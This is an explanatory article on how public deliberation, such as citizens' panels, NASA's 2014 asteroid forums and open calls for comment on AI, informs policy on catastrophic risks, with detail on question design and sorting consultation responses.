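# Public deliberation on catastrophic risk policy, and how its results become policy

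## What public deliberation on catastrophic risk is

In public deliberation on catastrophic risk, a group of members of the public learns about a very large danger, hears opposing views and discusses them, then judges what authorities should do. In March 2026, for instance, 150 randomly selected people from all 27 European Union countries met in Brussels to discuss how Europeans should prepare for pandemics, climate disasters and geopolitical crises. After two more sessions, they gave 20 recommendations to a senior official of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

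According to the European Commission's *Building a resilient Europe*, the panel considered how to empower and prepare all Europeans for crises, and how to make sure an existing EU preparedness strategy meets every citizen's needs. Its recommendations were practical. *Commission receives 20 citizens' recommendations to strengthen emergency preparedness in the EU* (2026) highlights one for door-to-door visits and brochures on how a household can manage alone for 72 hours, and another for a single set of visual and sound signals that people would recognise anywhere in the EU. War hardly came up. The Brussels Times reported in *'An eye-opener'* that an expert attached to the panel thought the subject was perhaps "out of scope", to keep it from taking over the discussion. A process that starts from pandemics and geopolitical crises can produce advice that would be equally useful in a long power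 cut, which is one reason to be exact about the size of the danger being discussed.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm so large that it could overwhelm a country's or the world's ability to respond. Most disasters are smaller than that. Euronews (2025) reported that Storm Boris in central Europe and the floods in Spain and Germany in 2024 killed at least 258 people in total, but the affected countries kept functioning. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. A repeat of it would be a catastrophe in this sense, as would the release of an engineered pathogen that spreads as easily and kills more often.

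An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard natural example is an asteroid about ten kilometres across, roughly the size of the one that struck the Earth 66 million years ago, at the end of the age of the dinosaurs. Every existential risk is also catastrophic, but humanity could recover from many catastrophes, as it did from the 1918 influenza pandemic.

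Policy on catastrophic risks differs from most other policy partly because governments have little experience to draw on. They usually learn from events, as when an earthquake exposes weak buildings and leads to a new building code. But catastrophes are rare, and some that worry specialists have never happened, so officials and the public often have no earlier case to learn from. The effects also cross borders. A country that pays for early detection of new pathogens protects neighbours that pay nothing, and one careless laboratory can endanger people in many countries. No national vote or panel represents everyone exposed to these risks.

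If prevention works, much of the benefit also goes to people who do not yet exist and so cannot vote or sit on a panel. Finally, the probabilities are disputed. Astronomers can calculate the orbit of a known asteroid, but for engineered pandemics, nuclear war or advanced AI, experts may disagree about both the odds and the model used to estimate them, a situation called deep uncertainty.

These features give reasons both for and against involving the public. Where experts cannot settle the odds, much of the decision is a judgement about how much to spend now, for whose sake and at whose expense, and specialists have no special authority over that judgement. But lay people know far less about engineered pandemics than about bus routes or care for the elderly, so how they learn about the subject, and from whom, matters more than in ordinary public engagement.

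### Four ways of asking the public

The same European work on preparedness also drew on two simpler methods, the first of which was an opinion poll. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular survey, held 26,411 one-on-one interviews in February and March 2024, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Eurobarometer Cypriots turn to social media for information on disaster risks* (2024). Verian, the firm that ran the survey, found in *Almost six in ten Europeans feel they are not well prepared* (2024) that almost six in ten respondents did not feel well prepared for a disaster. The Brussels Times reports that this result led the Commission to choose the panel's subject.

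The second was an open call for ideas on a website, held alongside the panel between January and June 2026. The UCP Knowledge Network's *Citizens' Engagement Platform* (2026) reports 357 contributions and 69 comments. The call was close to a public consultation, in which an authority invites comments on a proposal from anyone, so respondents select themselves.

The panel was a mini-public, a group chosen by lottery to resemble the population and asked to deliberate. The process did not include a referendum, in which the whole electorate votes.

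| | Who takes part | What they learn first | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample that the pollster draws to match the population | Nothing beyond the wording of the questions | Percentages for each answer |
| Public consultation | Anyone who chooses to answer | Whatever the authority publishes with its proposal | Separate comments, which officials read and summarise |
| Mini-public | A group chosen by lottery to resemble the population | Briefings and expert witnesses, followed by discussion | Joint recommendations, or survey results from before and after |
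| Referendum | Every eligible voter who turns out | Whatever campaigns and the media offer | A majority for one of the options on the ballot |

Mini-publics come in several forms. A citizens' assembly usually has 40 to 150 members, who meet over several days and write recommendations. A citizens' jury does much the same with fewer people. A deliberative poll usually has several hundred participants, who answer the same survey before and after deliberating and write no joint text. In work for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Ieva Česnulaitytė counted a process as representative and deliberative only if a public authority commissioned it, the organisers selected participants at random and balanced them by demographic traits, and the group deliberated face to face for at least a day. The first condition excludes anything that a company or campaign group organises,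 which matters for AI.

The methods have different weaknesses. A poll can measure how many people feel unprepared, but respondents may have formed their opinions on the spot. Consultations are open to all in theory, but in practice they favour people and organisations with the resources and motivation to respond, according to *The role of deliberative public engagement in climate policy development* (2022), a report for the Climate Change Committee, the UK's official climate advisers. A mini-public corrects for both faults, but it is small, so nearly everyone in the country takes no part and does not hear the evidence.

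Some places therefore combine mini-publics with referendums. In the US state of Oregon, a citizens' jury examines a proposal before a referendum, and every voter receives the jury's report with the voting papers. Ireland held referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion after mini-publics had discussed them.

### How much influence the public gets

The most widely used scale of public influence is the Spectrum of Public Participation, launched in 1998 by the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body. Marty Rozelle, Lewis Michaelson and Doug Sarno devised it. At each of its five levels, the authority makes the public a different promise. The promises below follow IAP2 (2018), and the formats come from another IAP2 version of the chart.

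| Level | Promise to the public | Formats that IAP2 places there |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | Fact sheets, websites, open houses |
| Consult | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how comments influenced the decision | Public comment, surveys, focus groups, public meetings |
| Involve | To make sure that the options under consideration directly reflect people's concerns, and report how their input influenced the decision | Workshops, deliberative polls |
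| Collaborate | To seek people's advice on solutions and adopt it as far as possible | Citizen advisory committees, consensus-building |
| Empower | "We will implement what you decide" | Citizens' juries, ballots, delegated decisions |

The last column needs care because IAP2 puts citizens' juries beside ballots at the top, yet most juries and assemblies only give advice. The level depends on what the commissioning body (the authority, company or organisation that orders the process and receives its results) has promised to do, so the same 150 people could be at "involve" or "empower". The Commission said the preparedness recommendations would "feed into" its strategy, which is nearer to "involve" than to "collaborate", although the panel had the size and length of a full citizens' assembly.

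Governments can also fail to keep their promise. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) used the spectrum to compare government calls for comment on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 submissions. They concluded that officials did not appear responsive to what they heard. If so, all three governments failed to give the feedback promised at the second-lowest level. This failure may explain a disagreement over terms. The OECD describes consultation as a two-way relationship in which government and citizens give each other feedback, whereas the Climate Change Committee report classes it as one-way communication from the public to policymakers. The OECD is describing how consultation ought to work, and the Committee's description is closer to what Aaronson and Moreno found.

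IAP2 is now revising the spectrum. Its survey on the proposals closed on 17 June 2026, and a working group sent recommendations to the association's international board in late July, according to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), a post by a consultant who took part in the discussions. Under the draft, "inform" would become an activity that supports the other levels rather than a level itself, on the ground that one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision. The other four levels would be renamed "providing input", "exploring together", "designing together" and "delegating authority". IAP2 had not adopted the changes at the time of the post, and the five original names are still in general use.

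### Advice, binding results and the chain between them

A result is binding when a law or a prior legal commitment obliges an authority to carry it out. It is advisory when the authority remains free to adopt, change or ignore it. The same format can produce either kind of result. An Irish referendum on the constitution binds the state, while the British referendum of 2016 on EU membership was legally advisory, though politicians found it hard to disregard. A duty to respond is an intermediate arrangement, in which a rule or pledge obliges an authority to answer each recommendation publicly with reasons but leaves the decision to the authority.

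Mini-publics are almost always advisory, and most of their advocates want them to be. The Climate Change Committee report, for example, describes them as a supplement to representative democracy. It also warns that ignoring their recommendations can reduce trust, so even an advisory process can have consequences for the authority that orders it.

A deliberative process of any format changes policy only if it completes seven steps. The European panel had completed four by the end of May 2026.

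1. Question. The commissioning body writes the remit, meaning the question together with the limits on what participants may recommend. The Commission asked about preparing citizens and about carrying out a strategy that it had already adopted.
2. Participants. Organisers invite everyone or select a group, in this case by lottery.
3. Information. Participants learn about the subject. A committee of outside experts supported the European panel.
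4. Judgement. Participants vote, rank options or draft a text. The panel produced its 20 recommendations.
5. Official response. The authority explains what it accepts and what it rejects. The Commission accepted the list at a ceremony, which is a receipt and not yet an answer.
6. Legal act. A parliament passes a law, a minister signs a regulation, or an agency changes a rule or a budget.
7. Implementation. Somebody prints the brochures and knocks on the doors.

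Organisers control the first four steps, and the last three are up to officials and legislators, many of whom took no part in the deliberation. For the 72-hour brochures, these officials and legislators are mainly in national governments, since the EU only supports and coordinates its members' civil protection. The Commission's outline of its panels, on its page for the *Closing Session of the European Citizens' Panel on Tackling Hatred in Society*, has four phases, which are participation, deliberation, follow-up and feedback. The outline ends with telling citizens what policy action followed, and does not include a legal act as a separate phase.

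### From technology panels to climate and AI assemblies

Selection by lot for public office goes back to ancient Athens, but mini-publics emerged in the 1970s, according to Escobar and Elstub in *The present of climate assemblies*. Germany produced the "planning cell", Denmark the consensus conference and Canada, in 2004, the citizens' assembly. The consensus conference grew out of technology assessment, which studies a new technology's likely effects on society to inform parliaments. The Danish Board of Technology, which did this work for the Danish parliament, held a consensus conference on genetically modified crops that developed a framework for introducing them. In Britain, a 2012 public dialogue informed the government's approach to licensing a fertility technique that replaces faulty mitochondria. NASA's 2014 citizen forums on asteroids belong to the same tradition. Institutions still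 link mini-publics to technology assessment. The European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, for example, lists the 2026 preparedness panel among its projects, under *Citizens' Panel on Preparedness*.

Organizers have used the method on a much larger scale for climate change. In 2009, World Wide Views on Global Warming ran 44 simultaneous mini-publics in 38 countries, with about 4,000 participants, ahead of that year's UN climate conference in Copenhagen. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 was the first national assembly to consider climate change, as one of several topics, and the French climate convention of 2019 was the first devoted entirely to it. Britain, Scotland, Denmark, Spain, Austria and Germany followed within two years. Escobar and Elstub report that at least 200 climate assemblies had taken place in Europe by 2024, across all levels of government.

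The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* counts 733 deliberative processes on all subjects between 1979 and 2023, nearly all in OECD member countries. Permanent or otherwise institutionalised ones rose from 22 to 41 between 2020 and 2023, and most were local or regional. The Commission's panels are an exception because they operate at the continental level. The panel on preparedness was the eighth since 2022, according to The Brussels Times' *EU randomly recruits 150 citizens to shape crisis preparedness*.

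AI became a subject for mini-publics in the 2020s. Belgium convened a citizens' panel on it in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. A year earlier, Meta, the owner of Facebook, sponsored a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with researchers at Stanford University. Meta could apply the results to its own products without new legislation, but no law required it to consider them.

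## Deciding whether to ask the public, and what to ask

Agencies usually manage catastrophic risks without asking the public. Specialists estimate how likely a disaster is and what would prevent it, and a minister or a legislature sets the budget. The main argument for asking is that the estimates do not settle the value judgements behind that budget, such as how much future lives should count.

### The value judgements inside risk policy

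Deciding how much weight to give future lives shows how much such a judgement can matter. Boyd and Wilson (2018), in *Existential Risks*, set out four positions that New Zealand could take. It could count everyone who will ever live there or only people alive now. In either case, it could count a future year of life in full or discount it, reducing its value for each year of delay.

Boyd and Wilson imagine a stable population of six million and an Earth that stays habitable for a billion years. Suppose also that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that the discount rate is 3 per cent a year. The life-years that New Zealand would lose in an extinction then come to roughly these totals:

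| | Every year counts in full | Later years count for less |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who will ever live | 6,000 trillion | 200 million |
| Only people alive now | 240 million | 139 million |

In the top row of the table, a programme that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 6 billion expected life-years without discounting and 200 with it. Scientific expertise can't settle which figure is right. Officials who compare costs and benefits still have to choose a cell of the table, and if they consult nobody, they impose their own choice. Boyd and Wilson write that policymakers, however good their evidence, "cannot unilaterally decree morality". They want the government to consult New Zealanders through citizens' juries, surveys, interviews and hui (Māori assemblies) before it decides how much to invest, and they suggest using a moderate discount rate in the meantime.

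They also raise the problem that someone who cares less about the future because it is far away may have to care less about the distant past too, including breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840. A person answering a poll could easily miss that link, but in a jury another member can point it out.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, find value judgements even earlier, in the definitions that specialists use. They criticise the "techno-utopian approach", as they call it, which they consider the most influential in the study of existential risk. Under one of its founding definitions, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity. A billion years of sustainable and fair life on Earth without major technological progress would then count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction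 in a nuclear war. An agency that uses this definition therefore also accepts a particular view of humanity's purpose.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share this view. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories the approach belongs to. The survey did not cover the general public, so it is weak evidence of what the public thinks. Cremer and Kemp accept that an uncommon view can still be correct, but they argue that relying on a single uncommon view is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is right. They ask researchers to find out what the public thinks, through surveys and deliberation, and to give strong arguments when they overrule the public's views.

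Neither paper shows that a deliberating public would make different choices from specialists, or better ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the definition that Cremer and Kemp criticise, thought it plausible that most people would favour reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation. Boyd and Wilson reply that somebody should hold that deliberation to find out.

### Objections to asking

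Many of these subjects are very technical. Few people can judge whether ramming an asteroid with a spacecraft would divert it, even after a day of briefings. Organisers can leave such questions to specialists and ask participants about the rest, though how far they can separate the two varies from case to case.

Another objection is that deliberation is too slow. A new pathogen can spread across a country in the weeks it takes to recruit a panel. The Odyssean Process combines expert judgement with citizens' deliberation on catastrophic risks. When its designers described it online, one reader pointed out that Covid-19 had required fast decisions. I think the objection is correct for the emergency itself.

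Governments can ask the public in advance about the rules that will apply in an emergency, such as who gets the first vaccines or how long a lockdown may last without a vote in parliament.

Briefings may also contain information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Participants often do not need the dangerous detail to make the choice. For example, a jury can decide whether laboratories should pay for screening DNA orders without learning which sequences are dangerous. If an agency cannot describe a choice without such detail, it should not put that choice to the public.

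The same reader raised a harder problem, arguing that the public's large say in UK planning decisions has led to very bad results because a new building's benefits to the wider economy are less tangible than its effects on the people next door. Protection from catastrophe is also a diffuse benefit, so the same problem could arise there.

Planning consultations mostly attract people who choose to object, whereas a mini-public chosen by lottery consists mainly of people who live nowhere near the site. But all its members are alive now, and most pay taxes. Organisers can at least state the diffuse benefit in every option, with a figure where they have one. Participants will then see the benefit, though they may still care more about the cost.

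### Separating fact, value and design

Most proposals on catastrophic risk mix questions of fact, value and design. An organiser can tell these apart by asking what would end a disagreement. Specialists should answer questions of fact, which better measurements would settle. The public can help to answer questions of value, on which two people could disagree even if they agreed on every measurement. Design questions are about which rule, agency or machine would best serve an agreed aim. Lawyers and engineers can draft the answers to these, and the public can set conditions that the draft has to meet.

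The separation is never perfect. A specialist who reports the probability of an existential catastrophe has already decided what counts as one, as Cremer and Kemp's example shows. Organisers should therefore tell participants where they drew the lines and let participants object.

Take the proposal to slow down frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose AI models. "Should the government slow down frontier AI development before it is too late?" would be a bad question because its last five words presuppose the danger that participants are supposed to assess. It also doesn't specify which models to slow down, for how long, or what sacrifices would be acceptable, so people who want a safety test and people who want a ten-year ban would both answer yes. Someone who fears that foreign companies would take the lead might answer no, yet accept a slowdown that other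 countries joined.

The proposal contains at least three questions of fact: how much a delay would reduce the chance of a severe accident, how fast developers abroad would catch up, and whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run. The value questions include how long people should wait for new medicines or higher incomes in exchange for a given reduction in risk, and how far a government may restrict private research. Which models the rule covers, who checks them and when the rule ends are matters of design. An organiser could then offer options such as these, with specialists' estimates in place of the general descriptions of cost:

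| Option | Main costs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Developers work at their own pace but report large training runs and serious incidents to a regulator | Paperwork for developers; the public bears the risk that the regulator learns of a danger too late | The government moves to compulsory testing if the regulator confirms a warning sign from a published list |
| Developers may not release a model above a set size until independent testers have passed it | Testing fees and months of delay; users wait longer for benefits, and small companies may struggle to pay | The rule lapses after three years unless parliament renews it |
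| Developers stop training models above a set size for 12 months | Lost investment and a longer wait for benefits; countries outside the agreement may gain ground | The pause starts only when the other leading countries join and accept inspections |

Participants can say which option they prefer and what new evidence would make them switch. Knowing what would make them switch is especially useful under deep uncertainty, because officials can still apply it after the evidence changes. Participants also need the right to reject all three options, since whoever writes the list has already made several judgements for them.

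### NASA's asteroid forums

NASA, the US space agency, faced this problem in 2014. Its Asteroid Initiative had two parts. The Asteroid Grand Challenge was an effort to find every asteroid that threatens human populations and work out what to do about it. The Asteroid Redirect Mission was a plan to bring an asteroid, or a piece of one, into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to study.

When NASA asked outsiders for ideas in 2013, Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST), a network of universities, science museums and think tanks, proposed citizens' forums and estimated that a pilot would cost under $200,000. Mahmud Farooque, who coordinated ECAST, and Jason Kessler, who ran NASA's Asteroid Grand Challenge, write in *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that NASA chose a cooperative agreement over a grant so that its staff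 could influence the design.

That influence soon caused trouble when ECAST's social scientists drafted broad questions about the initiative, which NASA's programme leaders took as a challenge to the mission itself. Scientists were already divided over the mission's merits, and its budget was in dispute. Shortly before a planning meeting in Boston that August, the space press reported on criticism of the mission, and a few NASA experts stayed away. Kessler's team attended, determined to discuss how to capture an asteroid but not why. ECAST eased the tension with a practice session on protecting a historic Boston church from rising seas, after which the NASA staff joined in readily. The final agenda did not ask whether the mission was worth flying.

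There was a reasonable case for not asking the public whether to send astronauts to an asteroid, because President Obama had set that goal and the managers who would receive the results could not withdraw it. The managers did have to choose between two versions of the mission. One spacecraft would enclose a whole asteroid about ten metres across in an inflatable bag, while the other would use robotic arms to lift a boulder of one to three metres from a much larger asteroid. ECAST moved the forums from December to November after NASA's leaders asked to see the results before choosing. According to *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015), the change cut the schedule from six months to five, and an extra month of testing would probably have spared participants some confusion.

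The forums took place in Phoenix on 8 November and in Boston on 15 November. Tomblin and colleagues report 98 participants in Phoenix and 88 in Boston, although their demographic table has 96 and 87. The organisers chose participants from applicants who had responded to advertisements, aiming to match each state's population and giving low priority to space enthusiasts. The match was poor on education and political views. About 58 per cent of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, against 28 per cent of American adults, and only 11.5 per cent called themselves conservative, against 40 per cent nationally.

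Each day began with a planetarium show. Participants then sat at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator, watched a short video before each of the four sessions, and could ask NASA experts questions.

| Session | Options | What participants preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids, 90 minutes | Keep the current system, extend the network on the ground, or observe from space | 88% chose observation from space |
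| Stopping an asteroid, 90 minutes | Civil defence, a spacecraft whose gravity slowly pulls the asteroid off course, a spacecraft that rams it, or a nuclear explosion | Nuclear explosion most often across ten scenarios, closely followed by ramming and civil defence |
| The redirect mission, 60 minutes | Capture a small asteroid or take a boulder | 76% chose the boulder |
| Journey to Mars, 60 minutes | Orbit with robotic exploration, a short landing, or a permanent settlement | 48% orbit, 17% short landing, 35% settlement |

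Tomblin and colleagues list 196 votes on Mars from 186 participants, so the last row is approximate.

In the session on stopping an asteroid, many participants disliked the nuclear option on ethical and political grounds and accepted it only for a likely impact that would devastate a continent or the planet. Some refused it even then. In the morning's first session, participants had favoured putting an international partnership led by the United States in charge, but after working through the impact scenarios they more often chose an international consortium that included NASA. Tomblin and colleagues suspect that the prospect of nuclear explosions in space was one reason for the change. In one scenario, 26 of the 27 written comments that mentioned governance concerned nuclear weapons.

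The choice between the small asteroid and the boulder was a good one to put to the public because specialists could not settle how much a bigger sample was worth compared with practice for defending the Earth or for going to Mars. Cost did not decide the matter either, since NASA expected each version to cost less than $1.25 billion. Some of the uncertainty was technical, such as whether the small asteroid would turn out to be half the expected size, or whether the robotic arms could free the boulder.

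In Boston, 91 per cent of participants voted for the boulder, compared with 62 per cent in Phoenix. Participants at 21 of the 27 tables chose the boulder, and those at four chose the small asteroid. Participants at the other two tables, both in Phoenix, reached no agreement because they thought exploration belonged to private industry. Supporters of the boulder often mentioned planetary defence and Mars, while supporters of the small asteroid tended to cite the larger sample or the chance to develop a way to clear space debris.

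The result should be read with some caution, because the background material described the boulder as better for planetary defence and participants had spent the whole morning on asteroid impacts. Tomblin and colleagues accept that the earlier sessions may have influenced the vote. A forum that began with space debris might have produced a narrower majority.

ECAST sent NASA an interim report on 1 December. NASA postponed its decision so there was time for more analysis, then chose the boulder in March 2015. The decision matched the participants' preference, but it is much harder to say whether the forums caused it. Kessler recalled in Issues in Science and Technology that the results were not among the final decision criteria, although NASA's leaders asked for a summary as additional information. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, would not call public support the deciding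 factor but said it was "maybe what pushed it over the threshold". He had already considered the boulder the logical choice and expected participants to agree.

In Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative*, a commentator who had written a paper with one of ECAST's founders argued that NASA could have chosen the boulder on technical merits alone, but that the forums allowed it to claim the choice also reflected public values. The evidence supports at most the conclusion that the forums made managers more comfortable with an option they already favoured. Their influence would have been better tested if participants had voted for the small asteroid.

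The Asteroid Redirect Mission never flew. The Trump administration proposed cancelling it in March 2017, and its budget office cited "increasing development costs", according to a Xinhua report in Sarajevo Times, *NASA’s asteroid redirect mission out in Trump’s budget request*. NASA's leadership issued a notice of defunding in April, and the agency was closing the mission down by June (Foust 2017, *NASA Closing Out Asteroid Redirect Mission*). NASA kept some of the work, including solar-electric propulsion and the search for near-Earth asteroids.

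Members of Congress had long doubted that the mission was a necessary step towards Mars, and they made no effort to save it. They were raising the "why" question that NASA had kept out of the forums. Participants had told NASA which of the two versions they preferred, but this did not help NASA defend the mission against people who wanted neither. A forum on the mission's purpose might have warned NASA of this weakness three years earlier, but its advice should have gone to Congress or the White House.

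### When not to convene

An organiser should start by asking the responsible official what decision is open, when it is due and which result would change it. If the official cannot answer, there is no open decision, and participants would be giving up their time for nothing. NASA, for example, had two options and a date for choosing between them. Farooque writes that other US science agencies have since supported much larger forums but have not used them to inform decisions about their programmes.

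Somebody with power over the decision, or with direct access to those who have it, must also agree to receive the results. Without a named recipient, nobody inside the authority is responsible for reading or answering the recommendations. At NASA, Kessler had a budget, support from the top of the agency and a mandate to work with outsiders. When he and Farooque looked back in December 2022, the agency had held no further forums of this kind, and Kessler argued that such work needs a permanent team.

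The last reason not to convene a panel is that the question is already settled. Evidence may have settled it, as when astronomers have calculated that a particular asteroid will miss the Earth. A government may have made its choice and want the panel only to endorse it. Or people may agree so widely that an opinion poll would do. NASA's session on detection came close to this kind of agreement, with 88 per cent of participants choosing to observe asteroids from space. Participants at most tables mentioned cost in their written plans, but the organisers did not ask them what NASA should give up to pay for the satellites. That question would have given them a real choice to make.

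## Running an open consultation on a risk proposal

An open consultation gives officials comments from the people who know or care most about a proposal, which choosing participants by lottery cannot guarantee. A virologist or a shipping company may notice an error that the department has missed. The organiser writes a background paper and a set of questions, publicises them, leaves time for comments, sorts the responses, publishes a reply and revises the proposal. Mistakes in the early steps are hard to fix later.

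### Three calls for comment on AI

Aaronson and Moreno compared calls for comment on AI in three countries and recorded how each government ran its call. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about AI models with open weights. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. Australia's industry department asked how to support responsible AI, and Colombia's science ministry asked about a draft "roadmap" for adopting AI ethically.

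Aaronson and Moreno listed the respondents, grouped them by how they described themselves, and looked for evidence that officials had used the comments.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment period | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Comments | 326 | 510, of which 447 published | 73 |
| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 161 (36%) | 1 (1%) |
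| Firms | 30 (9%) | 106 (24%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities and research bodies | 25 (8%) | 66 (15%) | 42 (58%) |
| Charities and civil society | 17 (5%) | 65 (15%) | 3 (4%) |
| Trade associations | 9 (3%) | 30 (7%) | No such category |
| Government bodies and staff | 0 | 5 (1%) | 8 (11%) |
| Other | 4 (1%) | 14 (3%) | 1 (1%) |

The Australian percentages are shares of the published comments. The Colombian column is not quite comparable with the others because all 73 respondents there filled in a form as individuals and were counted by the sector they worked in. A professor writing for herself, for example, counts under universities.

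### The paper and the questions

An organiser must decide how finished the proposal should be before the public sees it. An early discussion paper, as used in Australia, leaves more room for change but gives people less to test. A full draft is easier to criticise, but by then officials may be reluctant to alter it. Colombia released a full draft two days before its call opened, but the ministry did not attach it to the call, and one respondent reported difficulty finding it. A background paper has failed if people ask where it is or comment on a proposal it does not contain.

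A paper on catastrophic risk also needs to list the dangers it leaves out and give the reasons, or much of the comment will be about the omissions. Respondents need a private way to comment, because someone who knows of a weakness in a laboratory's security should not have to describe it in public. Australia accepted confidential submissions, so it did not publish them all. New Zealand's government warned people commenting on a 2025 hazards paper that anyone could ask for their submissions under freedom of information law.

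An organiser mostly has to decide how many questions to ask and how difficult to make them. NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Aaronson and Moreno found that some respondents seemed confused by the number of questions and their detail. Respondents in Australia and Colombia skipped questions too. An organiser can check for this problem by counting how many people answered each question. If only a handful of specialists answered most of them, it would have been better to ask everyone three or four plain questions and put the technical ones in an annex.

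### Publicity and time

Publicity determines who answers. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, announced the call in speeches at Washington think tanks, and the agency published a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. People could reply online, by post or by telephone, but Aaronson and Moreno found little sign of other outreach. The Colombian ministry used its website and its social media accounts, where it posted the call on 1 February, five days before the deadline. It told Aaronson and Moreno that it had also invited other state bodies. Nearly 80 per cent of its respondents claimed expertise in education, research and innovation, although the ministry had already consulted academics and industry leaders separately. The open call reached mainly the kind of people officials had already heard, which is a sign that the publicity failed.

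Australia did more, holding a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 roundtables with 204 in total alongside its written call for comments. More people took part in these live events than sent comments. The department did not release details of who attended, so outsiders cannot tell whether the events reached a different public. Timing may also partly explain the larger response. During the comment period, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made Australians more willing to comment on AI.

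They also criticise all three governments because less than 1 per cent of the population responded. This seems the wrong standard. One per cent of Americans would be more than three million people, who would still be self-selected, and NTIA could not have read their comments carefully. Hearing from each group with something distinct to say matters more. An organiser can list these groups before the call opens, check halfway through which ones have not responded, and telephone them.

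The length of the comment period has to balance the decision's deadline against the time volunteers need. A company can assign staff to a submission immediately, whereas a small charity may have to wait for its next committee meeting. Requests for more time, or a burst of thin comments on the last day, suggest the period was too short. Colombia allowed nine days for comments and published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, which left little time to reconsider anything, even with only 73 forms to read.

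### Sorting the comments

Officials who sort comments usually start by numbering each one and recording who sent it and what interest the sender has in the outcome. They then split the comments into points and give each point a code, such as "cost to small firms" or "doubts the estimate of risk". A codebook defines every code and gives an example. Two people code the same sample independently, and if they often disagree, they rewrite the definitions.

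Simple agreement can mislead, because two people will often agree by chance. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each decide that 30 of 100 comments mention cost, and they agree on 85 of the 100. By chance alone they would both say yes on 9 per cent of comments and both say no on 49 per cent, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. Many researchers would consider this usable but would still want to look at the 15 disagreements.

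Counting codes shows how often an argument appeared among the comments, not how many people in the country agree with it, and the two can differ greatly. If 60 per cent of a country of five million mildly favour a new laboratory safety rule and 5 per cent strongly oppose it, and one opponent in 100 writes in but only one supporter in 10,000, the department receives 2,500 comments against the rule and 300 for it. A similar imbalance may have affected the American call. Of the 241 individuals who responded, 81 gave no name, and Aaronson and Moreno found that these anonymous contributors strongly favoured open models. People who build things with open models had a much stronger reason to comment than people with a vague worry about misuse.

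Counting responses can mislead, because a trade association with thousands of members counts as one response, just as an individual does. Officials should therefore report the arguments by type of respondent and avoid phrases such as "most respondents supported", which readers easily mistake for a poll result.

Letter-writing campaigns make counts even less useful. An organisation drafts a text and its supporters send it under their own names. The senders are usually real people and the practice is legitimate, but a thousand copies contain one argument. Officials can record the argument once and note the number of senders, which indicates how well organised the campaign is and perhaps how strongly its supporters feel.

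An open consultation may also receive fake comments. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. Investigators for New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted more than seven million under invented names. Software can easily find identical letters, but people can now use a language model to word every letter differently and invent a job and family for each supposed author. Officials can write to a random sample of senders and ask whether they sent the comment, but this only works if the consultation required a working address.

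A better defence is to judge each argument on its merits, regardless of how many times it is submitted, so that ten thousand fake letters have no more influence than one. The fake letters still waste officials' time, and officials may miss the one letter that describes a real flaw.

Governments have begun to use AI to sort consultation responses. The UK government developed a tool called Consult that groups responses by theme, and the Scottish Government used it in 2025 on a consultation about cosmetic procedures. Such tools save a lot of reading, but they find frequent themes most easily. In a consultation on catastrophic risk, the most valuable comment may be one that nobody else makes, such as an engineer's explanation of why a backup system would fail in the same storm as the main one. People should therefore read every comment that the software cannot assign to a theme, plus a random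 sample of the rest. Whether people or software did the sorting, it has gone wrong if officials cannot trace a statement in the summary back to particular comments.

### The response, and what became of Australia's guardrails

In the published response, officials should explain what they heard, what they changed and why they rejected the rest. They can answer comment by comment or by theme. Answering by theme is more practical when there are many comments, but it makes it easier to skip an awkward request. It is a bad sign if the response only thanks people and describes their comments in general terms, without reporting any decisions.

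By this standard, the American and Colombian governments did poorly. In a speech on 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed, Davidson said that NTIA had "listened to concerns", but he did not say which. According to Aaronson and Moreno, NTIA's final report in July did not show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia's ministry wrote that comments had "improved" its roadmap and later told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had analysed every contribution carefully. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes, so nobody could check these claims. Publishing a version with the changes marked would have shown what was different and taken very little work.

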